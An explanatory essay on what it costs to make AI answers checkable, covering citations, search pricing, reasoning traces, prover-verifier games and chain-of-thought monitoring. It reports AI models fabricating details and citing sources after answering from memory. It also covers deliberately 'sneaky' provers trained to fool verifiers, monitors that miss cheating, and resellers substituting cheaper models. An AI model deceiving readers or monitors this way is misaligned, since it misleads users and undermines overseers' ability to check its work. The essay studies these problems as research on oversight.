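# The price of making AI outputs verifiable and the competitive pressure to skip it

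## What makes an AI answer checkable, and which costs that adds

An AI system's answer is verifiable to the extent that someone other than the system can easily and reliably establish that it is right, or how it came about. Developers can make answers more verifiable by having the model cite documents, showing the text it wrote while working towards the answer (its reasoning trace), logging what the system did, marking the output's origin or, in mathematics and some software, supplying a formal proof that a program can check. All of these methods cost money or reduce performance, and most give people more to read. Companies that sell AI answers compete on price, speed and quality, so a seller who leaves out the evidence may be able to undercut one who supplies it.

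*Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (Insurance Journal, 2026) gives a teaching case in which a customer asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a building, and a clerk has an AI model draft the reply. According to the draft, the insurer has approved the claim, the deductible (the part of the loss that the customer pays) is $1,000, and the money will arrive next week. But nobody has decided whether the policy covers the damage, the deductible in the policy summary is $5,000, and the model made up the payment date. The setting is fairly ordinary. *Insurance Industry's Use of AI* (Logan, Leonelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 76% of insurers had begun using generative AI in their daily operations.

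To check the statement that the policy covers the damage, the clerk would need the exact clause from this customer's policy. She would also need the steps that lead from the clause to the conclusion, for example that wind rather than flood caused the damage and that no exclusion applies. With a record of what the system consulted, she could check whether it had read the current policy or last year's, and whether it had opened the claims file, the only place she could learn that nobody had decided yet. If her employer had tested and approved a particular model, she would also need proof that this model wrote the draft.

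The record matters again if the customer disputes the outcome. According to the National Law Review, lawyers in coverage disputes use discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, mainly to find out where an adverse decision came from and how it was made. If an algorithm made or shaped the decision, its opacity can make the reasons hard to know and therefore to challenge, as Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026) describes in litigation over health insurance claims.

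### Right, supported, and produced as claimed

Checking an AI answer can mean checking whether it is right, whether its source supports it, or whether the system produced it in the way its citations and seller imply. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports how often AI answers are both correct and supported by their sources. Oumi, which sells tools for building custom models, ran questions with known answers from a public test set called SimpleQA through Google Search and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the results page. One model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another judged whether the cited text supported every claim in it. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited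 text also supported about half of the claims in the incorrect overviews, so a reader who checked one of those claims could have found it supported and still come away with a wrong answer.

The 39% figure has limitations. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on everything in the overview, so one unsupported extra fact was enough to fail. It also checked claims against only the text fragments that Google linked, though Google's model may have read more of each page. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Even with these limitations, there is still a gap between accuracy and support, and the two can move in opposite directions. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google changed the underlying model, accuracy rose from 89% to 94% while the share of answers both correct and fully supported fell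 from 52% to 38%.

An answer can be fully supported by its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. If an endorsement (a later amendment to the policy) had changed the customer's deductible and nobody had updated the summary, a model that quoted the summary would give the clerk the wrong deductible with an accurate citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews an earlier benchmark in which correctness and source support had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

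It is harder to establish whether the system produced the answer as claimed, because a model can answer from its training and then cite whichever retrieved document fits. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on it. To test whether correct citations were also faithful, they took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

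*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models and found that they drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims it could classify from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims, about as often as to the rest. The exact rates depend on the tampering used in the test. One model's rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years instead of 18 to 40. Earlier work put the share of such after-the-fact citations as high as 57%, but the 2026 paper reproduces that test and adds a control that the original lacked, so the lower range is probably more reliable.

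Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, a model that judges whether a passage entails a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. That can't fully explain their own result, because the edited passages no longer contained the value the model gave, and the checker still missed the conflict. Weak checkers look like part of the problem too, although three other checking models did no better.

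If the clerk reads the cited clause and it supports the answer, it matters little whether the model used that clause, unless the model passed over others that count against the answer. It matters much more when she reads one citation in twenty and trusts the rest. A model that fills in the usual deductible instead of taking it from the policy will be right about typical policies and wrong about unusual ones, with a citation in both cases. Her spot checks will mostly land on typical policies, where the answers are right.

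Checking that an answer was produced as claimed also means checking which model produced it. This is hard for a customer who sees only outputs, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could bill for one model and run a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial "shadow" interfaces, found substitution widespread among the resellers it examined, including one that billed for OpenAI's GPT-5 while its outputs matched the fingerprint of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. An answer from a substituted model might still be correct and supported by its source.

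### The base price of an answer

Developers sell access to their models by the token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. They charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, which include the question, the instructions and any documents sent along. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says output costs more because a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but has to write its answer one token at a time.

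Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models, until 31 December 2026. Suppose the clerk sends 1,000 tokens, about 750 words of question and policy summary, and gets back a 500-token email. The price is

1,000 × $0.75/1,000,000 + 500 × $3.75/1,000,000 = $0.00075 + $0.001875 = $0.002625,

or about 380 such answers to the dollar. That is a convenient yardstick for everything one might add to the answer. It is also a moving one. Both rates double on 1 January 2027, which takes the same email to $0.00525. A customer who can wait for batch processing pays half the standard rate, and one who wants priority pays nearly double. Google Cloud does not charge for requests that fail, but "fail" means that the server returned an error. A wrong answer costs the same as a right one.

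The application company pays the list price. The provider pays the inference cost, which is the cost of running the trained model to produce the output, and outsiders can only estimate it. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference computing for GPT-5 and the products sold with it, against $6 billion of revenue, a gross margin of around 30%. For Anthropic, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue was 2.08 times computing costs that quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra points out that these costs include computing for purposes other than serving customers, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin. PitchBook puts the lowest prices on the market below the cost of serving the models.

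At a 30% margin, the clerk's email would cost its provider about $0.0018, though Google's actual margin may be much higher or lower. A developer that bills by the token earns revenue from an extra thousand tokens of evidence, while one that sells flat subscriptions only bears the expense, so the two have different incentives to include it.

### Four costs, and who bears them

Adding evidence to an answer takes more computing. At the Gemini rates, each additional 1,000 input tokens cost $0.00075 and each additional 1,000 output tokens cost $0.00375, and Google bills the reasoning trace as output. Sending the full text of a 10,000-word policy instead of a summary adds about one cent, nearly four times the price of the original email. Each web search query has a separate fee. These sums are small, but they add up with use. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that total corporate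 spending on AI was rising even as token prices fell, because companies were using so much more AI.

Engineering costs, by contrast, are largely fixed, so large sellers can supply the same evidence for far less per answer than small ones. Someone has to connect the assistant to the policy archive, keep the index current, build the log and test all of it. If that work costs $100,000, an insurer that generates a million answers pays ten cents for each, about 38 times the base price. A software company that spreads the same cost over a hundred million answers pays a tenth of a cent for each.

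Making answers checkable can also make a system less accurate or slower. A model trained to write answers simple enough for a weaker checker to follow may get fewer of them right, and a system that looks up the policy before answering keeps the clerk waiting. These losses don't appear on an invoice, so they are easy to overlook when comparing two products on price.

The checking cost is the time and money that a person or machine spends to establish whether one answer is right. At $30 an hour, two minutes of the clerk's time cost a dollar, as much as generating 380 emails. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on this imbalance. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power, while the supply of human hours limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They note that the first AI products to spread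 widely were those whose output a person could judge in seconds, such as chat and images. Their model is theoretical, and cheaper machine checkers would soften its conclusion, though they warn that one AI model checking another may share its blind spots.

Ten seconds of the clerk's time are worth about eight cents, so a citation that saved her that much time would be worth adding even if it made the answer ten times as expensive to generate. But the savings would go to the clerk and her employer, who pays for the time she spends checking, while the expense would fall on other companies. The model developer pays for the computing and may give up some capability in training. The application company, which builds the insurance assistant on top of the model, pays for the tokens and most of the engineering.

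Two other groups may be harmed even though they bought nothing. Owners of the cited sources can lose readers when a summary replaces a visit. Webb mentions a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026, though AI summaries may not explain the whole drop. Errors also harm third parties. A customer who believes the $1,000 figure may order repairs that she can't afford if the correct figure is $5,000. Wilson Elser's *AI in Insurance Claims and Legal Practice* warns that a wrong coverage decision can expose the insurer to a suit for bad faith, so the insurer bears some of that harm, but much of it may still fall on others.

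### Adding them up

The full cost of an answer is then

generation + evidence + storage + checking + expected loss from errors not caught.

Evidence and storage costs include extra computing and each answer's share of the engineering. Lost accuracy raises the last term, which is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that nobody notices and by the resulting harm.

Lowering one cost can raise another. Suppose, for illustration, that five drafts in a thousand understate the deductible by $4,000, that someone has to pay the difference whenever the error is missed, and that the clerk costs $30 an hour. Suppose too that a careful check catches four errors in five, and a glance at a reassuring citation catches two in five.

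| How the office handles the draft | Generation | Evidence and storage | Checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, no check | $0.003 | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| No evidence, clerk searches the policy for 4 minutes | $0.003 | $0 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Clause cited, clerk reads it for 1 minute | $0.003 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.51 |
| Clause cited, clerk glances at it for 10 seconds | $0.003 | $0.01 | $0.08 | $12.00 | $12.10 |

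One cent of evidence saves $1.50 of the clerk's time if she reads the clause. If she only skims it because there is a citation, the office saves another 42 cents on checking, but the expected loss rises by $8. This assumes that whoever chooses the procedure also pays for the mistakes. If the customer bears the loss, the office has only the other costs to consider, and the draft with no evidence and no check goes from the most expensive option to the cheapest, at about a quarter of a cent.

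## Citations: how they are produced, what they cost and how often they hold up

To produce a cited answer, an AI system writes a search query, retrieves documents, puts passages from them into the model's prompt, generates the text, links claims to passages and displays the result. Developers call this grounding. Most of these steps add cost or delay, and any of them can break the link between a claim and its source.

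### From the query to the link on the screen

A system with a search tool doesn't always use it. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, Claude models search when a request depends on current or changing information and answer directly when it draws on stable knowledge. If the clerk's question about storm damage looks like general insurance knowledge, the system may not search at all. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The answer stops streaming while each search runs.

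Retrieval often returns only a short extract from each page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found from activity logs that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked almost entirely from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly 90 words. It opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 it cited, although Anthropic's tool may have included more of each page with the search results. A model that relies on extracts can miss an exception further down the page, and such exceptions are common in insurance policies.

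The retrieved text then goes into the prompt. In Anthropic's sample response, one search for a mathematician's birth date brings the input to 6,039 tokens. To reduce the input, newer Claude models can write a short program that keeps only what looks relevant in the results. That saves tokens, but a passage that limits the model's claim won't reach the model if the program discards it.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes one method of linking claims to passages. Software splits each document into sentences, the model picks sentences to support each claim, and the software turns those choices into quotations with locations, such as page numbers. The quotation should therefore match the document, but the model may pick one that doesn't support the claim. Scanned documents without extractable text, such as an old policy that survives only as an image, can't be cited. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee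 a citation for every item. It warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a format that other programs can read, may produce few citations or none, which is a problem for companies that feed the answers into their own software.

Users may see less of a source than the system has. Anthropic limits quotations from web pages to 150 characters, which is too short for many policy clauses. It requires companies that show the output directly to users to include the citations, but leaves companies that rework the text to decide with their lawyers how to display them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim should link to specific evidence and be easy to check, with contradictions left visible. Linking to the clause instead of the whole policy could give the clerk the one-minute read assumed earlier rather than the four-minute search.

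### What a search adds to the price

Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 search queries after the first 5,000 each month, and does not bill the retrieved text as input. If the clerk wants her email to include the state's legal deadline for paying claims, the system has to find it on the web. One search adds $0.014 to an email that cost $0.002625, for a total of $0.016625, or 6.3 times the base price. If the search fee stays the same, the multiple will fall to 3.7 when Google's token prices double on 1 January 2027, because the base price will be higher.

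| Searches for one answer | Search fees at $14 per 1,000 | Total price in 2026 | Multiple of base price | Total price in 2027 | Multiple of base price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.0026 | 1.0 | $0.0053 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $0.014 | $0.0166 | 6.3 | $0.0193 | 3.7 |
| 2 | $0.028 | $0.0306 | 11.7 | $0.0333 | 6.3 |
| 3 | $0.042 | $0.0446 | 17.0 | $0.0473 | 9.0 |
| 10 | $0.140 | $0.1426 | 54.3 | $0.1453 | 27.7 |

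Google's earlier price, which still applies to its Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models, is $35 per 1,000 grounded prompts, however many searches each prompt triggers. The newer price of $14 per 1,000 searches is lower for a prompt that needs one or two searches and higher for a prompt that needs three or more. A comparison that takes ten searches costs 14 cents in fees instead of 3.5. Extra searches are free under the earlier price, but each adds 1.4 cents under the newer one, which gives developers a reason to cap the number.

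The free allowance has shrunk too. An older version of Google's price list, with the same $14 fee, included 1,500 free requests a day, or about 45,000 a month. A later version included 5,000 free prompts a month, and the current one includes 5,000 free queries. A developer making 45,000 single-search requests a month, spread evenly, would have paid nothing under the oldest of these lists and would pay $560 now.

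Anthropic and OpenAI charge a lower fee but also bill for the retrieved text at the model's input rate. The fee is $10 per 1,000 searches at both companies, according to their documentation and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic bills for the text again in each later turn of the conversation. At Gemini 3.7 Flash's token price, the fee and 6,000 tokens of results would together cost $0.0145 per search, almost the same as Google's fee. On an expensive model, the text costs far more than the fee. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs $8 per million input tokens, so the same results add $0.048 to the $0.01 fee. The clerk's email would cost $0.028 on Astra without a search and $0.086 with one.

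Under these billing rules, a developer who pays Google saves money by searching less often, while one who pays Anthropic or OpenAI also saves when the model reads less of what each search finds. The number of searches can be hard to predict with all three providers. *Heads up*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, warns that one request can trigger several searches that the customer doesn't see.

The clerk's most important source is the customer's policy, which isn't on the web, and searching private documents costs less than searching the web. Google Cloud charges $2.50 per 1,000 prompts for grounding in a customer's own data. OpenAI charges the same per 1,000 file searches, plus ten cents a day for each gigabyte stored after the first. If a search of the policy archive returned 3,000 tokens of clauses at Flash's input price, it would add $0.00475 to the cost of the email, about half the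 cost of sending the full text of a 10,000-word policy.

Quoting the clause can be nearly free. Anthropic does not count quotations as output tokens, or as input tokens when the application sends them back in later turns, although turning citations on adds a few input tokens. At Flash's output price, ten quotations of 80 tokens each would cost $0.003, more than the original email.

Some practitioners put the overall cost of citations much higher. tianpan.co's *The Retrieval Citation Tax* estimates that requiring citations typically adds 25–40% to the bill for a system that already retrieves documents. Its main evidence comes from an unnamed legal-software team that budgeted for a 5% increase and saw monthly spending rise by 34%. But the rise came after a large new customer had started using the product, and the post does not separate the cost of that customer's usage from the cost of the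 citations.

The mechanisms it describes are easier to test. It puts the increase in answer length at 20–40%, and describes teams that raise the number of retrieved passages from five to ten or fifteen to avoid missing a source. A version of the clerk's email that already draws on five 400-token passages costs $0.004125 at Flash's prices, excluding any search fee. The longer answer adds 9–18% to that cost, and going from five passages to eight adds another 22%, for a total increase of 31–40%. With ten passages, the total increase is 45–55%. The estimate is therefore plausible for a product that already retrieves documents and starts retrieving more. It is far too low for a product that adds a web search to every answer, which raises the cost of the clerk's email by 533%, and probably too high for one that only turns on citations for documents it was already sending.

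### How often the cited page supports the claim

Made-up sources, which have got lawyers into trouble in court, are the easiest failure to catch, because a program can test whether a page exists. A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch, since a person or another model has to read the page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* treats the two failures separately.

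In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used questions from a set of 130 to test 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page, then a model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of claims judged to be supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checked only that the link worked and the page was on topic would miss most of the unsupported claims.

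The test was strict in ways that probably lowered the scores. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model had not meant to source, and it failed a claim when the judge was uncertain. The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions, because the reported rates at which models produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130. The models tested are several versions behind those on sale at the end of 2026.

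Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that on DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from what people ask the AI search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. DRACO penalizes errors most heavily in medicine and law because of how much they matter there, so a low score in those fields would not by itself mean that models cite medical or legal sources less accurately.

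Scores vary partly because studies use different rules for what counts as a good citation. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, rates a cited passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, a policy page that gives a $5,000 deductible would pass as a source for "the insurer has approved your claim, with a deductible of $5,000", even though the insurer hasn't approved the claim. Onweller and colleagues' fact check should fail the same sentence. A seller could truthfully advertise a score from either test as citation accuracy.

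A citation can also be real but have little to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) presents a system for business research and compares its citations with those of rival research agents, using twenty outputs from each. About 40% of the valid citations from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. None of BizSage's 894 citations were made up, but its developers were testing their own product, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

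A report's conclusion can be too strong even when each sentence has support. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, they had one AI agent collect supporting evidence from all the cited documents and another look for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and they counted 3 or more as material overstatement. On the largest of their four datasets, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

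Those shares may be somewhat high. Two people independently scored 73 of the conclusions, and the first agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts of material overstatement. The two also disagreed with each other fairly often, since deciding whether a claim goes too far is partly subjective. The differences between the systems are too large for such disagreement alone to explain.

### Searching more and reading more

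When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained almost as likely to work, and the pages almost as likely to be relevant. If every call were a search at Google's price, the fees would rise from under 3 cents to $2.10 per report. A longer report may still contain more supported claims in total, but it also leaves the reader with more unsupported ones to find.

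Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models get worse at matching claims to their sources as the amount of material grows. I don't put much weight on the exact decline because some of the percentages are consistent with samples of only a few dozen claims.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found that, within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more likely to overstate their conclusions. Systems that cited more documents did tend to overstate more, but part of that pattern is due to Gemini Deep Research, which was extreme on both measures.

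Reading the sources properly seems to help more than finding additional ones. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced overstatement nearly as much.

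In a related test where the models revised their reports, the cited documents totaled about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet. At Flash's input price, they would cost 9 and 24 cents to process, the same as roughly 11 and 29 seconds of the clerk's time. That should be worth paying for anyone who would otherwise have to open the pages and look for missing qualifications. But a seller that charges a flat subscription bears the expense on every report, and the benefit is hard to see on the screen.

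Extracts chosen for their relevance to each claim improved the revised reports at least as much as the full documents did, using only 11,000 and 65,000 tokens. The real saving is smaller, because the agents had to read the documents for each claim before choosing the extracts.

### Pages read but not credited

AI systems that search the web often read pages they don't cite. LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question, published logs of about 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. About 16% of the answers involved no recorded web search, although search was on, and 30% contained no citations. Google's Gemini models gave no citations in 92% of their answers, counting only links in the text of the answer. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten pages and left five uncited.

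When two models answered the same question, each extra page that one of them visited was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model, after controlling for topic, answer length and the opposing model. Perplexity's own models covered almost that whole range, which suggests that the rate depends more on how a company sets up retrieval than on any technical limit.

A model may leave a page uncited because it found nothing useful there, so an uncited page hasn't necessarily been denied credit. The logs are also incomplete. OpenAI's models appeared to cite nearly every page they visited, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the logs, so the company had probably removed some entries. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

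The system might open both the policy summary and the endorsement that changed the deductible, but cite only the summary. If the clerk checked that citation, she would not learn that the endorsement existed.

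## Readable reasoning: longer output, lower accuracy or both

If the system opened both the policy summary and the endorsement, the clerk could find in its reasoning trace what the citation left out. The trace might include the line where the model compared the two deductibles and picked one, or it might go straight from the clause to "the insurer has approved your claim". Unlike a citation, which supports a single statement, a trace can connect the clause, the cause of the damage and the exclusions to a conclusion.

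A second model, called a monitor, can also read the reasoning trace to judge the first model's behavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read the trace with monitors that see only the actions and the final answer. Those that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting. Training rewards a model for reasoning that leads to right answers, so the trace tends to include considerations that mattered to the answer.

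The trace is useful evidence but still an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures even on tasks that the model could not do without writing out its reasoning. These are more surprising than failures on easy tasks, where the model could settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards.

### What 4,000 tokens of reasoning cost

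At Google's output rate, the 4,000 tokens of reasoning that Gemini 3.7 Flash might write before drafting the clerk's email add

4,000 × $3.75/1,000,000 = $0.015.

The email then costs $0.017625, or 6.7 times the base price, slightly more than the same email with one web search. Google's price increase on 1 January 2027 will double the cost of the reasoning to three cents and leave the multiple at 6.7. Switching to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash saves nothing, since its prices are the same and will double on the same day. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers also pay for reasoning tokens they can't see.

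The price of verifiability is only the part of the 1.5 cents spent on reasoning beyond what accuracy requires. Developers have models reason mainly because it makes the answers better, so a buyer who wants a better answer gets the trace as a by-product. On a hard coverage question, the extra cost might be close to nothing. If the clerk only needs a deductible copied from the policy, the model may not need to reason at all, and then the full 1.5 cents is the price of verifiability.

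Having the clerk read the trace costs far more than generating it. Four thousand tokens are about 3,000 words, which take twelve and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute and cost $6.25 at $30 an hour. A monitor at Flash's prices could read the question, the trace and the answer and write a 100-token verdict for less than half a cent. A trace for the clerk therefore has to be short and easy to follow, while one for a monitor can be long if it is complete.

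### The legibility tax

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied whether people can follow a model's solutions to grade-school math problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the final answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less reliable. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

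To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

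The verifier trains on the deceptive solutions in its next round, so it is less likely to miss the same mistake again. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak reader can distinguish from convincing fakes.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version where the verifier commits to a strategy first, the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties can hold. Real models only approximate the idealized version, and the experiments tested soundness against a limited set of attacks.

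The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often right. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax, which OpenAI describes as giving up half the improvement from training for correctness alone.

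Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how much checking takes place. Suppose a checker misses a share *m* of the wrong answers when solutions are readable, and twice that share when they aren't. The errors that get through are

readable model: 0.40 × *m*

correctness-only model: 0.20 × 2*m* = 0.40 × *m*.

The readable model's answers are quicker to check, but more of them fail and have to be redone, so the two models come out equal. If nobody checks, the readable model is worse because it makes twice as many errors. This calculation is rough, because the contractors' errors also included rejecting correct solutions. Still, it suggests that a 20-point drop in accuracy is too large for most buyers, even those who check every answer.

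Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the tax. They trained the model's working itself to be readable, which may have restricted how it could solve problems. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They used only one fairly easy set of problems with known answers, so the tax on a coverage decision could be quite different.

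The verifier's size also affects how accurate and readable the solutions are. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions, but they were also hard to read. Better training settings might fix both problems, but finding them takes more training runs.

### A second model to write the explanation

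Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having another turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned through a similar game to rewrite the solver's work, without changing its answer, so that a small verifier could check it.

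On 1,024 school math problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with the translator got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model that Kim and Lee trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3% right. The legibility tax probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause.

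The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. The deceptive translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust. The translations also generally became shorter and more structured. But a preliminary run with a smaller verifier brought little improvement, and Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They have shown that a translator can avoid the loss of accuracy, but not yet that it saves human checkers time.

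A translator also reproduces wrong answers, which made up 43% of the solver's output. That's fine if the readable version exposes the mistake, but harmful if it only makes the mistake more persuasive. Like a citation added afterwards, the justification may not describe how the solver got its answer, but the clerk could still use it to check the answer against the policy.

In Kim and Lee's experiment the solver and the translator each had about 7 billion parameters, and each could write up to 2,048 tokens. For the clerk's email, a translator at Flash's prices would read 5,500 tokens (the question, the trace and the draft) and might write a 500-token explanation, for

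5,500 × $0.75/1,000,000 + 500 × $3.75/1,000,000 = $0.006.

That raises the cost of the email to about 2.4 cents, nine times the base price. A 2,048-token explanation would raise it to 2.9 cents. The shorter explanation recovers its cost if it saves the clerk one second.

If a wrong answer did only a dollar of damage, the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, 20 percentage points of accuracy, would cost an average of 20 cents per answer, over thirty times the price of the translation. A developer who can avoid losing accuracy by paying for extra computing should nearly always do so.

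### The monitorability tax

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task or relied on a particular hint. To measure it, the company built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in the model's situation and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behavior changed. For the insurance assistant, that could mean adding a note with a different deductible. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model followed. In a third group, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can measure directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

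The main score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. On science, math and coding tests, a small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more computing per token, so it can do more of the work without writing it out.

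The small model needs more computing in total to match the large model's capability, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the capability a developer gives up if it keeps total computing fixed. A developer with extra computing can let the large model reason for longer or use the same total computing to run a small model that reasons for much longer. The second option is easier to monitor but slightly less capable.

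Suppose a large model costs four times as much per token as Flash and needs 250 tokens of reasoning to draft the clerk's email, while Flash needs 4,000 to do equally well. The large model's email costs $0.01425 and Flash's costs $0.017625. The tax is about a third of a cent, or 24%.

OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, and it could matter more here than the computing. If Flash writes 200 tokens a second and the large model writes 100, the clerk waits 22.5 seconds instead of 7.5. The extra 15 seconds of her time cost 12.5 cents, 37 times the computing tax. The delay costs nothing if she works on something else meanwhile or the drafts run overnight. Long reasoning is therefore much cheaper to add to batch work than to a chat, where the user is waiting for the answer.

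The size of the tax is also uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once. The company notes that its medium-sized model was well off the trend, which could be chance. OpenAI also measured capability on math, science and coding, the subjects it had trained the models on. A small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, such as reading an oddly worded insurance policy, which would make the tax higher.

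Asking the model a follow-up question is a cheaper way to get more reasoning to read. OpenAI tried questions such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, with the original trace still in the model's context. This made the models easier to monitor, particularly those that had reasoned little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, and a monitor that saw only the reply gained less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. For the clerk's email, a follow-up with 500 tokens of output would cost about 0.6 cents. If the insurer asked one on every twentieth email, the average cost would be 0.03 cents per email.

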